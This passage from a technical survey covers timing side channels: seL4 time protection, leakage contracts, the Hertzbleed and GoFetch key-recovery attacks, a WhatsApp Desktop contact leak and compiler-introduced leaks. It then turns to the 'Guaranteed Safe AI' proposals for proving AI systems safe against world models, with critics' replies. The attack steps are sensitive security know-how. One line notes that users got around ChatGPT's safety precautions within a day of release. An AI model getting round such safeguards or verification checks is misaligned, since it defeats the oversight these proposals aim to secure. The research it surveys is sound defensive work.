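During the first three steps, the clock may reveal something about the previous program because the flushes take varying amounts of time. After the last step, the clock shows the same time whatever that program did.

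The researchers checked this proof in Isabelle in 2023, for a generic operating system. Applying it to seL4 means changing the kernel's existing proofs of correctness and security, and Sison describes that work as still under way in 2026. The result will hold only if all the processor's hidden state is of one of the two kinds, programs affect this state only through the memory addresses they use, and each flush has a known worst-case time.

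### How a leakage contract works

Time protection does not stop a program from revealing its own secrets, for instance through how long it takes to answer a request. Programmers avoid this by writing constant-time code, which is safe only if the processor leaks nothing beyond what they expect. A leakage contract is a formal statement of that expectation, which can be proved about the processor.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, defines such a contract as a rule that lists what each instruction may reveal. A contract might state, for example, that every memory access reveals its address. Applying the rule to each instruction in a run gives the run's contract trace. The hardware trace is what an attacker can observe in each clock cycle. Let C(s) be the contract trace and H(s) the hardware trace of a run that starts in state s. A processor satisfies the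 contract if, for all starting states s and t with the same hidden state:

*If C(s) = C(t), then H(s) = H(t).*

An attacker can therefore tell two runs apart only if the contract already does.

Reineke illustrates this with a processor that has just two instructions. One loads a fixed number into a register and takes one cycle. The other divides one register by another, which takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. The contract is that each division reveals its divisor. Suppose R1 holds a secret and the program is:

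```
load   R2, 7
divide R3, R1, R2
```

The hardware proof shows that the processor satisfies the contract, since only the divisor affects its timing. The software proof shows that the program's contract trace is the same for every value of the secret in R1, because the divisor is always 7. Two runs with different secrets therefore have equal contract traces, and the hardware proof guarantees that their hardware traces are equal too, so an attacker who sees every cycle learns nothing about R1. Neither the programmer nor the hardware engineer needed to know anything about the other's work.

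If R2 held the secret instead, the software proof would fail. The hardware proof would fail if the contract were false, for example if it allowed a division to reveal only the number being divided. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 would then give equal contract traces, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32. A more exact contract would reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, which would also allow programs that divide by a secret known to be at least 2.

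Contracts can also cover speculation. A processor vulnerable to Spectre violates the usual constant-time contract, but it may still satisfy a weaker one that also allows leaks of the addresses the program would use after the processor guesses wrong. Programmers must then make sure those addresses don't depend on secrets, and the tools for checking speculative constant-time code can help.

### Processors proved to satisfy a contract

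Researchers have proved contracts for several small open-source RISC-V processors, including DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex, and for a simple design that executes instructions out of order. The VeloCT method works on BOOM, a much more complex processor, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use on secrets. It excludes branches and memory accesses even when they use public data. Others have derived contracts for CVA6, the core used in Cheshire, by observing test programs, but these contracts may miss some leaks. Reineke explains that researchers can't analyse commercial processors this way because their designs are secret.

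Most of these proofs assume that the processor computes correct results. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) used the proof assistant Rocq to prove correctness and the absence of timing leaks together. Their main processor runs a subset of RISC-V in a four-stage pipeline, with branch prediction, interrupts and communication with outside devices. They also verified a simpler three-stage design.

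Their proof compares the processor with an imaginary copy that has no access to secrets because its data memory holds dummy values. The copy takes branch outcomes and the addresses of memory accesses from the contract trace. If the copy's timing always matches the real processor's, that timing can depend only on public information and what the contract reveals.

Interrupts made this harder because the instruction after which a processor handles one is not fixed. A processor could leak a secret bit by handling the interrupt immediately if the bit is 1 and later if it is 0. seL4's verifiers had faced a similar problem with choices their specification left open, and they removed those whose outcome another program could see. Lau and colleagues left the timing of interrupts to processor designers but required that it depend only on public information.

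When the researchers tried to prove the usual constant-time contract, they found an omission in it. One of the processor's registers holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. If a program writes a secret there, the secret determines which instructions run after an interrupt, and an observer may notice. The contract did not list such writes as leaks, and the researchers could not complete the proof until they added them. Earlier work on constant-time software for RISC-V had the same omission because it covered only the instruction set, not a processor.

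Lau and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether compiled code is constant-time, and proved it sound. This took about two days. Adding branch prediction to the processor and its proof took less than a day. They applied the checker to an implementation of the Salsa20 cipher and combined the result with the hardware proof to prove that the signals leaving the processor have the same timing whatever the key and message are. This theorem holds even if the contract contains a mistake, because the contract was only a step in the proof. It also doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, because the checker examined the compiled code.

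The theorem still depends on a description of memory that the researchers did not verify. That description allows memory's response time to depend on the addresses a program uses but not on the data stored there. GoFetch, a 2024 attack on Apple processors, exploited hardware that violates this assumption. The theorem also covers only one core and excludes power consumption. Lau and colleagues confirmed that standard tools could turn the design into a circuit for a programmable chip, but did not test it in a complete system.

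### Small security devices

Engineers can verify a device that runs only one program without a general contract for its processor. Certificate authorities, for example, keep their signing keys in hardware security modules, separate devices that produce signatures but never release the key. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) proves that one such module leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. The module has 2,300 lines of code and a circuit described in 13,500 lines, and the proof covers the signals on the module's wires in every clock cycle.

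Athalye lists leaks that can enter at different levels of such a device. A programmer may compare a PIN with a guess one digit at a time. A compiler may turn constant-time code into code that branches on a secret, as the Clang compiler did with Kyber, an encryption method. On some processors, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. A proof that runs from the specification down to the circuit covers all these leaks, but it applies to one program on one processor. Lau and colleagues object that this approach offers no general way to verify the parts separately and reuse them.

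### Testing closed processors

Outsiders can't prove a contract for a processor whose design is secret, but they can look for violations. A tool called Revizor, which Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues published in 2022, does this automatically:

1. It generates a random program and several inputs.
2. It calculates the contract trace for each input and pairs up inputs whose traces are equal.
3. It runs the program on the real processor with each input and records the hardware traces, for example which parts of the cache the program used.
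4. If two paired inputs give different hardware traces, the processor has revealed something that the contract does not allow.

Revizor can detect a leak without information about which part of the processor caused it. Reineke reports that it can rediscover Spectre and several related attacks. In 2023 its developers made it faster by discarding programs that caused no visible speculation and by generating inputs guaranteed to have equal contract traces. They then found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Jana Hofmann and colleagues used the same approach to study what processors do speculatively after an error, such as an access to forbidden memory, and found three more vulnerabilities. A similar tool, Scam-V, uses a solver to construct the programs and paired inputs, and it led to the discovery of a leak in ARM's Cortex-A53 that is also linked to speculative execution.

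Testing can refute a contract with one reproducible difference, but no number of tests without one can prove that the contract holds. Suppose a processor multiplies faster only when an operand has one particular 32-bit value. A million pairs of random inputs contain two million values out of about 4.3 billion possible ones, so the chance of hitting the right one is roughly 0.05%. More tests would raise that chance, but a tool that compares only cache contents would still miss the faster multiplication because it doesn't compare timing.

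Statistical methods are also limited to known attacks. Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed against a processor, without simplifying the processor first. Most of their experiments needed only about 20 simulated runs to reach 90 to 95% confidence.

### A leak in WhatsApp Desktop

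Adding side channels to a model can reveal problems in software that has passed a conventional proof. In *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations*, Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2026) studied WhatsApp Desktop, whose source code is secret. In the compiled program, they located the code that sets up and encrypts conversations, and automatically extracted a mathematical model of its behaviour.

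The researchers first used the model to examine forward secrecy, the property that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. They simplified the full model from nearly 33,000 lines to about 2,600, but the automatic provers still could not finish. They therefore left out the details of memory and replaced the initial key exchange with a private channel that gives both users a shared key. With this smaller model, two provers confirmed forward secrecy. The analysis also confirmed that an attacker who copies a user's complete state can continue to compromise later conversations, a weakness already known in the messaging app Signal.

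The researchers then added a leakage contract to the part of the code that starts a conversation. Under this contract, an attacker can see every branch and every memory address. Using a different prover, the researchers found that an attacker could tell whether a user was contacting someone for the first time.

The leak comes from a one-time key. According to WhatsApp's description, the first person to start a conversation receives this key for the recipient from the server, which then deletes it. The app runs extra instructions if it receives such a key, and these leave traces in the processor's instruction cache. A malicious program on the same core can detect the traces by filling the cache and then timing access to it, as Osvik and his colleagues did with AES.

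An attacker could use this to map a victim's contacts. He creates a group with the victim and a third person, which makes the victim's app set up an encrypted session, and checks whether the extra instructions ran. If they did not, the victim and the third person had probably been in touch before. Nasrabadi and colleagues give the example of a government that wants to know whether a journalist has spoken to a whistle-blower. They built a working demonstration and reported the problem to Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in March 2025. Meta confirmed that the app was vulnerable.

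The leak doesn't contradict the proof of forward secrecy, because the attacker learns who has been in contact but not what they wrote. The forward-secrecy model could not represent which instructions the processor ran. A contract that treats every branch as visible is enough to find the leak, without any knowledge of WhatsApp's cache behaviour. The attack requires a malicious program on the victim's computer, so it is harder to carry out than one over the network.

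### Whether manufacturers will honour a contract

seL4's developers hope to close whole classes of timing channels without knowing how the hardware works in detail. Gerwin Klein set out two conditions for this in 2021. The documentation must make clear which instructions might change hidden state, and the processor must provide ways to divide or reset that state. The 2023 proof supports his view, since it does not depend on how caches replace data or what a branch predictor remembers. If a manufacturer adds a new kind of predictor, the proof still applies as long as the flush instruction resets it. This is a clear improvement on Lampson's suggestion that operating systems list every covert channel and block each one.

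However, the flush must reset everything. Heiser thinks a manufacturer could check this without great difficulty by showing that every register in the circuit is either documented or reset by the flush. Outsiders could also check an open design such as Cheshire, but they have to trust the manufacturer of a closed one, and Klein accepts that software can do little about an undocumented register. With the leak through Intel's second-level cache, for example, the team had flushed or divided everything it could and still had to guess at the cause.

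Some shared hardware, such as the connection to main memory, has no stored state to flush. Two programs running at the same time on different cores can signal to each other by varying how heavily they use the connection. When a program might leak data deliberately, *Time Protection* avoids this by allowing only one partition to run at a time. An Intel feature limits each core's use of the connection, but only approximately, so it doesn't close the channel.

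Manufacturers have begun to make limited promises about timing. Processors from ARM and Intel offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. Reineke points out that this does not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and that nobody has yet worked out how to express the promise precisely as a leakage contract. Manufacturers have the designs and could try to prove that the promise holds, but he thinks their processors are probably too complex for current methods.

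## Leaks through clock frequency and prefetching, from 2022

By 2022 cryptographers had a precise rule for writing code whose timing reveals no secrets, and verifiers had proved that several pieces of code followed it. Two attacks then recovered keys from code that followed the rule, one through the processor's clock frequency and the other through the prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data early.

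### The constant-time model

In the constant-time model, an observer sees every branch, every memory address and the inputs of any instruction whose duration depends on them, but not the values that a program adds, shifts or copies. Code is constant-time if secrets do not affect anything the observer sees.

Suppose a program must set r to x if a secret bit is 1 and to y if it is 0. An `if` would reveal the bit through the branch, so programmers write this instead:

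```
mask = -bit
r = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The program executes the same instructions either way and uses no address that depends on the bit.

Bond, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2017), in *Vale*, turned the rule into a theorem about assembly code. They added an imaginary record to their model of the processor, the trace, to which each instruction appends whatever the observer would see. Take two runs of a program, from states s and t to states s′ and t′. The program is free of leaks if, whenever s and t have the same public data and the same trace so far:

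*s′ and t′ have the same trace and agree on every location that the attacker can read afterwards.*

The team wrote an analyser that checks a program one instruction at a time, tracking which locations hold only public data. It rejects the program if a branch, an address or a variable-duration instruction might depend on anything else. The team proved that the analyser never accepts a program that leaks, so they did not need a separate proof for each program. When they ran it on their translation of OpenSSL's code for the SHA-256 hash function, it found no timing leak, but it found that the code left data derived from its input in memory. OpenSSL's developers acknowledged this and declined to change the code.

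Beurdouche, Zinzindohoué and Protzenko presented HACL* (2017), a whole library verified at a higher level. Its programmers wrote it in F*, a language designed for proofs, and treated secrets as opaque values that code can't compare, branch on or use as an index. An automatic translation into C preserves the verified properties, and an ordinary compiler can then turn the C into machine code.

Bond and colleagues wrote that by proving the trace independent of secrets, "we also prove that the running time is independent of secrets". This inference assumes that nothing in the hardware outside the trace affects how long a program takes. They knew that power consumption also depends on data, but excluded physical side channels because remote attackers can more often exploit digital ones.

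### Hertzbleed

In 1998 Paul Kocher described how to find cryptographic keys by measuring a device's power consumption. For years this required a probe on a smartcard or similar device. Later attackers read the power meters built into ordinary processors. Operating systems can prevent this by restricting access to the meters.

*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can extract secrets from modern Intel and AMD processors using only timing measurements. These processors run fast until they reach a power or temperature limit, then lower their frequency to stay within it. Under a heavy load, an Intel i7-9700 ran at 4.5 GHz for about eight seconds, then dropped to between 3.9 and 4.0 GHz to stay within its 65-watt power limit.

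The frequency the processor settles at depends on the data as well as the instructions. Power consumption rose with the number of ones in a value and with the number of bits that changed from one value to the next. When the researchers shifted the same value over and over, the processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at the lower frequency if the value contained more ones. The instructions take the same number of cycles for any value, but a billion cycles take 227 milliseconds at 4.4 GHz and 233 milliseconds at 4.3 GHz.

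Because the frequency reflects the average power over millions of cycles, an attacker has to make one secret bit affect a great deal of work. SIKE, a method of agreeing on keys that was meant to resist quantum computers, allowed this:

1. The server uses its 378-bit secret key one bit at a time to process a ciphertext. The attacker, who already knows the earlier bits, sends an invalid ciphertext that produces a zero at the next bit if that bit differs from the one before.
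2. Once the zero appears, most of the remaining computation also works on zeros. This takes less power, so the processor runs faster.
3. The attacker sends 300 copies of the ciphertext at once and times the last reply. About 660 milliseconds means that the two bits differ, and about 662 or more that they are the same.
4. He repeats the measurement 400 times, takes the median and moves on to the next bit.

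The researchers attacked from another machine on the same network, and recovered the full key from Cloudflare's CIRCL library in 36 hours and from Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH in 89 hours. They sent 1,000 copies at a time to Microsoft's library. In both cases they found the last 14 bits by trying every possibility.

SIKE had a security proof that relied on the server rejecting invalid ciphertexts. The server rejected all of the attacker's ciphertexts, but the time it spent processing them before rejection leaked information, as in Lucky Thirteen. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have invalidated the proof.

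Both libraries were written to be constant-time, but the researchers don't describe either as formally verified. A Vale-style proof would not have prevented the attack, because the zeros don't change the branches or addresses that make up the trace.

Two programs on one machine can use the same effect as a covert channel, which Wang and colleagues ran at 30 bits per second. Time protection, as its designers have described it for seL4, does not include resetting the chip's temperature.

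### GoFetch

Ordinary prefetchers predict what a program will need next from the addresses it has already used. In a constant-time program, those addresses don't depend on secrets, so the predictions don't either. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the data. When it finds a value that looks like an address, it fetches whatever is stored there, which speeds up programs that follow chains of addresses through memory.

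In 2022 Jose Rodrigo Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discovered such a prefetcher in Apple's M1 processor. They believed it became active only when a program went through an array of addresses and used each one, which cryptographic code seldom does. In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a single read is enough to activate it. The prefetcher checks every value in the cache line that the read brings in, including values the program didn't read.

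In the masking example above, suppose the attacker sets x to a number that looks like an address. If the secret bit is 1, r becomes x. The program stores r and later reads it back as ordinary data, but the prefetcher treats it as an address and loads the line at that address into the cache. The attacker detects the new line by running another program on the same machine and timing that program's memory accesses. If the bit is 0, r is y and that line stays out of the cache. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on a constant-time swap, a standard routine that uses masks in a similar way.

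Attacking complete ciphers took more ingenuity. The Go programming language's RSA software begins decryption by reducing the ciphertext c modulo a secret prime p. This leaves c unchanged if it is smaller than p and otherwise turns it into a number the attacker can't predict. With p = 61, for example, 40 remains 40 but 70 becomes 9. The attacker fills the lower part of c with copies of a memory address and uses the upper part to test a guess about p. If the prefetcher follows the address, the reduction left c intact, so c was smaller than p. Each test reveals one bit of p, and once the attacker has 560 of the 1,024 bits, a known mathematical method recovers the rest.

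The table shows the average times for the four attacks, all on an M1.

| Algorithm | Software | Time on the victim's machine | Later computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Go | 49 minutes | almost none |
| Diffie–Hellman, 2,048 bits | OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | almost none |
| Kyber-512 | reference code | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium-2 | CIRCL | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

For Dilithium, a signature method, the attacker also had to collect signatures on four billion messages first. All four programs follow the constant-time rule, and again the researchers don't describe any of them as formally verified. OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same machine fall outside their threat model, and Go's developers rated the attack low severity.

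### Changes to algorithms and processor modes

Cloudflare and Microsoft responded to Hertzbleed by making their SIKE software check each ciphertext before using the key, which slowed it by 5% and 11% respectively. The check stops the attack on SIKE but not other attacks that exploit clock frequency. Switching off Turbo Boost, which lets Intel processors exceed their base frequency, kept the frequency constant in the Hertzbleed team's tests but made the machine considerably slower. Even this may not be enough if someone changes the processor's power limits. Chen Liu and colleagues lowered those limits, which requires special privileges, and extracted keys from Intel's dedicated AES instructions.

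Programmers can also use blinding, which mixes random numbers into a computation so that an attacker can't control the intermediate values. It can help against both attacks, but programmers have to adapt it to each algorithm, and it makes some algorithms much slower.

ARM and Intel processors have data-independent timing modes, called DIT and DOIT respectively, that fix the number of cycles certain instructions take. Chen and colleagues found that DIT also disables the prefetcher on Apple's M3, but not on the M1 or M2. According to the *GoFetch* attack's website, Intel's mode disables a similar prefetcher on its 13th-generation processors. In April 2024 Hector Martin found a hidden setting that disables the prefetcher on the M1 and M2, but macOS did not support it at the time. None of these settings helps against Hertzbleed, because they don't fix how long each cycle lasts.

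Apple and Intel recommend using these modes only while a program handles secrets, to avoid slowing down everything else. Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SecDMP*, showed that the prefetcher can still come across secrets while a program works only on public data. The secrets may share a cache line with public data, the processor may load them after a wrong guess, or a prefetcher may bring them in. The researchers rebuilt four prefetcher designs on an open RISC-V processor and demonstrated leaks of each kind.

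They proposed that programmers mark secret areas of memory and that the prefetcher ignore whatever is marked. They proved that a prefetcher built this way adds no leaks about marked data beyond those the same processor would have without it. Programs took 0.36% longer on average. The guarantee depends on programmers marking every secret.

Sprengers and colleagues also modelled Apple's existing prefetcher, but their model omits a behaviour that Chen and colleagues had noticed on the M1. When a program read through an array of random numbers, the chip followed addresses stored beyond the end of the array. Sprengers and colleagues suspect that a second prefetcher fetches the extra data, but they left this out because they don't know the mechanism. Their proof for the new design doesn't rely on the Apple model, because the proof allows the prefetcher to do anything with unmarked data.

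### Compilers that undo the rule

A compiler can break constant-time code before any processor runs it. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM. They ran each program with different keys and compared the branches it took and the memory addresses it accessed. In five of the eight libraries, a compiler had introduced operations that depended on secrets. Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 7.5% contained a branch that depended on a secret and 6.4% contained a memory access that did.

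HACL* was one of the five. Its code for a common elliptic curve chooses between two values with a mask, as in the example above. Several versions of LLVM recognise this pattern as a choice and simplify it. For RISC-V and 32-bit Intel processors, LLVM 13 to 15 replaced the mask with a branch on the secret whenever optimisation was on. For two other kinds of processor, LLVM used the secret to select an address.

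Schneider and colleagues found leaks in binaries of HACL*, which is formally verified, whereas Hertzbleed and GoFetch did not affect a verified implementation. HACL*'s developers had claimed secret independence for an intermediate form of the code, not for every binary, so their theorem still holds. Schneider and colleagues looked for dependence on secrets and did not try to recover keys, and some of the leaks may be impossible to exploit.

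To preserve constant-time behaviour as well as results, a compiler must ensure that whenever two runs of the source code have the same trace, the corresponding runs of the machine code do too. Researchers have proved this for a version of CompCert, but few projects use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower code.

The alternative is to check the machine code itself. Bond and colleagues avoided the problem by verifying assembly code, and *DALC-CT* (2026) checks traces of low-level code for timing variation. However, a test of one binary stops applying when the code is recompiled. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, newer compilers introduced more leaks than older ones, probably because they optimise more aggressively.

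### Apple's corecrypto

Apple designs the processors that GoFetch attacked. It also develops corecrypto, the cryptographic library on more than 2.5 billion of its devices. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes how Apple verified the library's versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standardised forms of Kyber and Dilithium.

The proofs establish functional correctness. Engineers translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing algorithms, and used a tool to check that the translation matched. A second tool converted the result to Isabelle, the proof assistant that seL4's verifiers use. There the engineers proved it equivalent to the published standards in more than 50,000 steps. They then proved each hand-optimised assembly routine equivalent to the C routine it replaces. They also found a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that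 could, in rare cases, have produced wrong results without failing any existing test.

The proofs don't cover Apple's measures to protect the library against timing leaks. Apple's programmers follow strict rules to keep secrets from affecting execution time and to stop the compiler from weakening that protection. They also turn on DIT, write the most sensitive routines in assembly, and look for leaks with simulation and testing. The proofs assume that the compiler works correctly, but a correct compiler can still turn a mask into a branch.

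### Few mechanisms, many instances

Hertzbleed and GoFetch both relied on known physical effects. Power analysis was 24 years old when Hertzbleed appeared, and in 2020 Manuel Kalmbach and colleagues had already built a covert channel using Turbo Boost. As early as 2002, engineers had proposed prefetchers that search data for addresses. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warned in 2021 that such prefetchers could leak a program's entire memory, and a year later they reported one in a commercial processor.

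Almost every timing leak since the 1970s comes from a few mechanisms: hardware adapts its speed to data or to past activity, programs share that hardware, and compilers preserve results without preserving timing. Specialists can use this list to decide where to look, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did. But they can't determine from it which values affect a particular chip's speed, and each new optimisation can add more. To prove that nothing leaks, they need either the details of the chip or a promise from its manufacturer, such as a leakage contract.

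Verifiers can add some of these effects to the constant-time model. Gilles Barthe and colleagues added a data-dependent prefetcher to a model and found leaks in cryptographic code that had counted as constant-time. Power is much harder to add, because nearly every value a processor handles affects it. If the trace recorded all of those values, ordinary encryption software would fail verification, since it has to compute with its key. Wang and colleagues think that only techniques such as fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, could remove every statistical link between secrets and the values being processed. They regard masking, which randomises those values, as more realistic, although masked software has leaked through power consumption in practice.

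## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world, from 2023

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed using formal proofs to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm. The model behind such a proof must describe much more than a computer. If the AI runs a power grid, for example, the model has to include the grid, the weather and the people who use the electricity.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, combined these proposals into one framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

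### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts, none of which requires understanding how the AI works internally. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its environment, and the safety specification states which of these changes are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It then produces a certificate that others can check, either a proof that harm never occurs in the model or an upper limit on the probability of harm in the model.

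Without a world model, a verifier could prove only that certain inputs never lead to certain outputs. It could show that a robot never runs its motor above a given speed, but not that the robot never injures anyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of allowing too much. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide:

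| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

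A sound abstraction leaves out detail but still allows everything that can really happen (R ⊆ M). One system can use a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

### A bound that holds for a set of models

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, like the chance that a die lands on six. With Knightian uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown. A modeller can express Knightian uncertainty by including every possibility, which turns the model into a set of models. The verifier must then prove that the AI system meets its specification in all of them.

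Suppose an AI plans a hospital's electricity supply. Records show that the power line fails on 1% of winter days. A new type of backup generator fails to start between 2% and 10% of the time, but the exact rate, q, is unknown. The specification allows a power cut on at most 0.08% of winter days.

If the failures are independent, the chance of a power cut is 1% × q, which is between 0.02% and 0.1%. The verifier rejects the plan because the limit must hold for every q and is exceeded when q is 10%, even though the middle of the range, 0.06%, would pass. The AI then proposes two generators. The worst case is now 1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01%, so the verifier issues a certificate.

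That certificate depends on the failures being independent. Suppose severe cold can bring down the line and stop both generators from starting. All three could then fail together on as many as 1% of winter days, a hundred times the certified figure. The wide range for q does not protect against this, because no model in the set includes the cold.

Dalrymple and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

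Someone has to supply ε, and an attacker can change it. Before anyone had reported Rowhammer, an engineer could have measured how often memory made errors in normal use, but that rate would not have shown how often it would fail under attack. Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's co-authors, accepts that a probability is enough only for events that an adversary can't affect.

### Proofs grounded in physics

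In 2023 Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark made a more ambitious proposal. They argued that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible, and that the laws of physics set absolute limits on what it can do. Their plan starts with simple hardware, such as sensors, memory and processors. Each component would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these components into larger systems and verify each system using the proofs of its parts.

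Tegmark and Omohundro apply their proposal to terrorists who want to make a virus with an AI's help. The AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones that spread the virus would each work only with a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues support this focus on hardware by saying that attackers have already hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, citing Mutlu and Kim's review of Rowhammer. But Seaborn and Dullien's Rowhammer attacks broke only unverified systems. Verified systems with the same memory were just as vulnerable, so the argument for verifying hardware doesn't depend on a verified system having already been hacked.

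Omohundro has suggested dealing with Rowhammer by writing a formal model of the memory chip that includes its electromagnetic and material physics, and using it to prove which access patterns can flip bits. A translator would then turn each program into an equivalent one that provably avoids those patterns.

The translator would have to consider all the programs on a machine together. If 139,000 accesses to a row between refreshes can flip a neighbouring bit, two programs that each access that row 80,000 times can flip it too, although neither reaches the limit alone. Engineers would also need the unpublished layout of the rows. A complete physical model should predict even undiscovered effects. A model of only the disturbances known when Omohundro made his suggestion would have missed ColumnDisturb, which researchers reported later.

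Omohundro accepts that an adversary may act at a deeper level than the model describes. Mechanical engineers have good models of steel beams, but these fail if someone has tampered with how the steel was made. He therefore wants formal models to include weaknesses in the assumptions of the levels above them, though the modeler still has to think of those weaknesses.

### Doubts about modelling the physical world

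Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a formal tool to look for design errors in the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson also points out that no physical product comes with proofs of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro want, although such proofs would be very valuable.

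Nora Ammann, another of the framework's co-authors, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. It also doesn't need the complete measurements of the starting conditions that Dickson had thought necessary.

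Giving a quantity a range works well if the modeller has thought of that quantity, because he can widen the range until he is confident. An unknown effect is harder to cover. One way is to let a whole component do anything and prove the system safe without relying on it, as measurement-device-independent key distribution does with Eve's relay. But nobody can treat every component this way, because nothing can be proved about a system whose parts may all do anything.

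The most concrete disagreement is over DNA synthesisers, which Dalrymple and colleagues want to make provably unable to produce certain pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

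Ammann replies that a safety proof needs much less. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation covers only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets it in, the virus can't infect anyone. Ammann accepts that this test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and that a complete defence built on it is beyond current capabilities.

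Her test takes far less work than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A certificate that the sequence can't enter cells by itself would be correct, but it would not prevent this.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough world models are possible, because an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. But a safety proof has to cover every route an attacker could take, and the attacker needs only one that works. Seaborn and Dullien, for example, took over a computer with Rowhammer without a complete model of its memory.

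Proponents argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The developers of seL4 defend their published list of assumptions in much the same way.

### The biology laboratory and the cost of caution

Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports research on formal verification but turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. He considers safety a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, and doubts that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for such a system. He asks what model and specification would prevent dangerous outcomes in a biology laboratory without stopping the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on altering the genes of wild populations and on preventing pandemics.

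Ammann responds to such doubts by narrowing the specification so that it has to capture only the states a system must avoid in a particular setting, not everything people value. A narrower specification is easier to write, but it only partly answers Hatfield-Dodds. A rule strict enough to exclude every dangerous experiment would probably exclude some of Esvelt's too, just as Ammann's virus test excludes some gene therapies.

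Guaranteed limits on a calculation can also be too wide to be useful. Interval arithmetic, a simple way to find such limits, replaces each number with a range. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method calculates x − x as if the two copies of x could differ. It therefore gives a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0), although the true answer is always 0. Over the many steps of a large neural network, the ranges can grow until they rule out nothing.

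Omohundro replies that better methods keep track of how quantities are related. He also thinks nobody needs to verify the network. The AI could instead write a simpler program to do the job and a proof that the program is safe. Another critic expects these programs to perform so much worse than the AI that nobody would choose them.

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 against several of the proposed projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. One of the framework's co-authors was interested, and they discussed terms requiring a verified design and several working locks by the end of 2026. Someone else pointed out that they should first agree on what counts as picking. A custom device that opened the lock in a surprising mechanical way probably should count, but a robot arm taking the key from someone's pocket should not. The co-author later put the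 chance of success below 10%, because no suitable project had started in the previous six months.

### Self-driving cars

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, argued that proofs can work for physical systems if the claim is narrow enough. His example was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules for self-driving cars. Under one rule, a car must always be able to accelerate for the length of its reaction time, then brake, and still stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian.

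Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches someone who is standing still. The car has a reaction time of half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², and brakes at 6 m/s².

1. Before braking, the car covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second.
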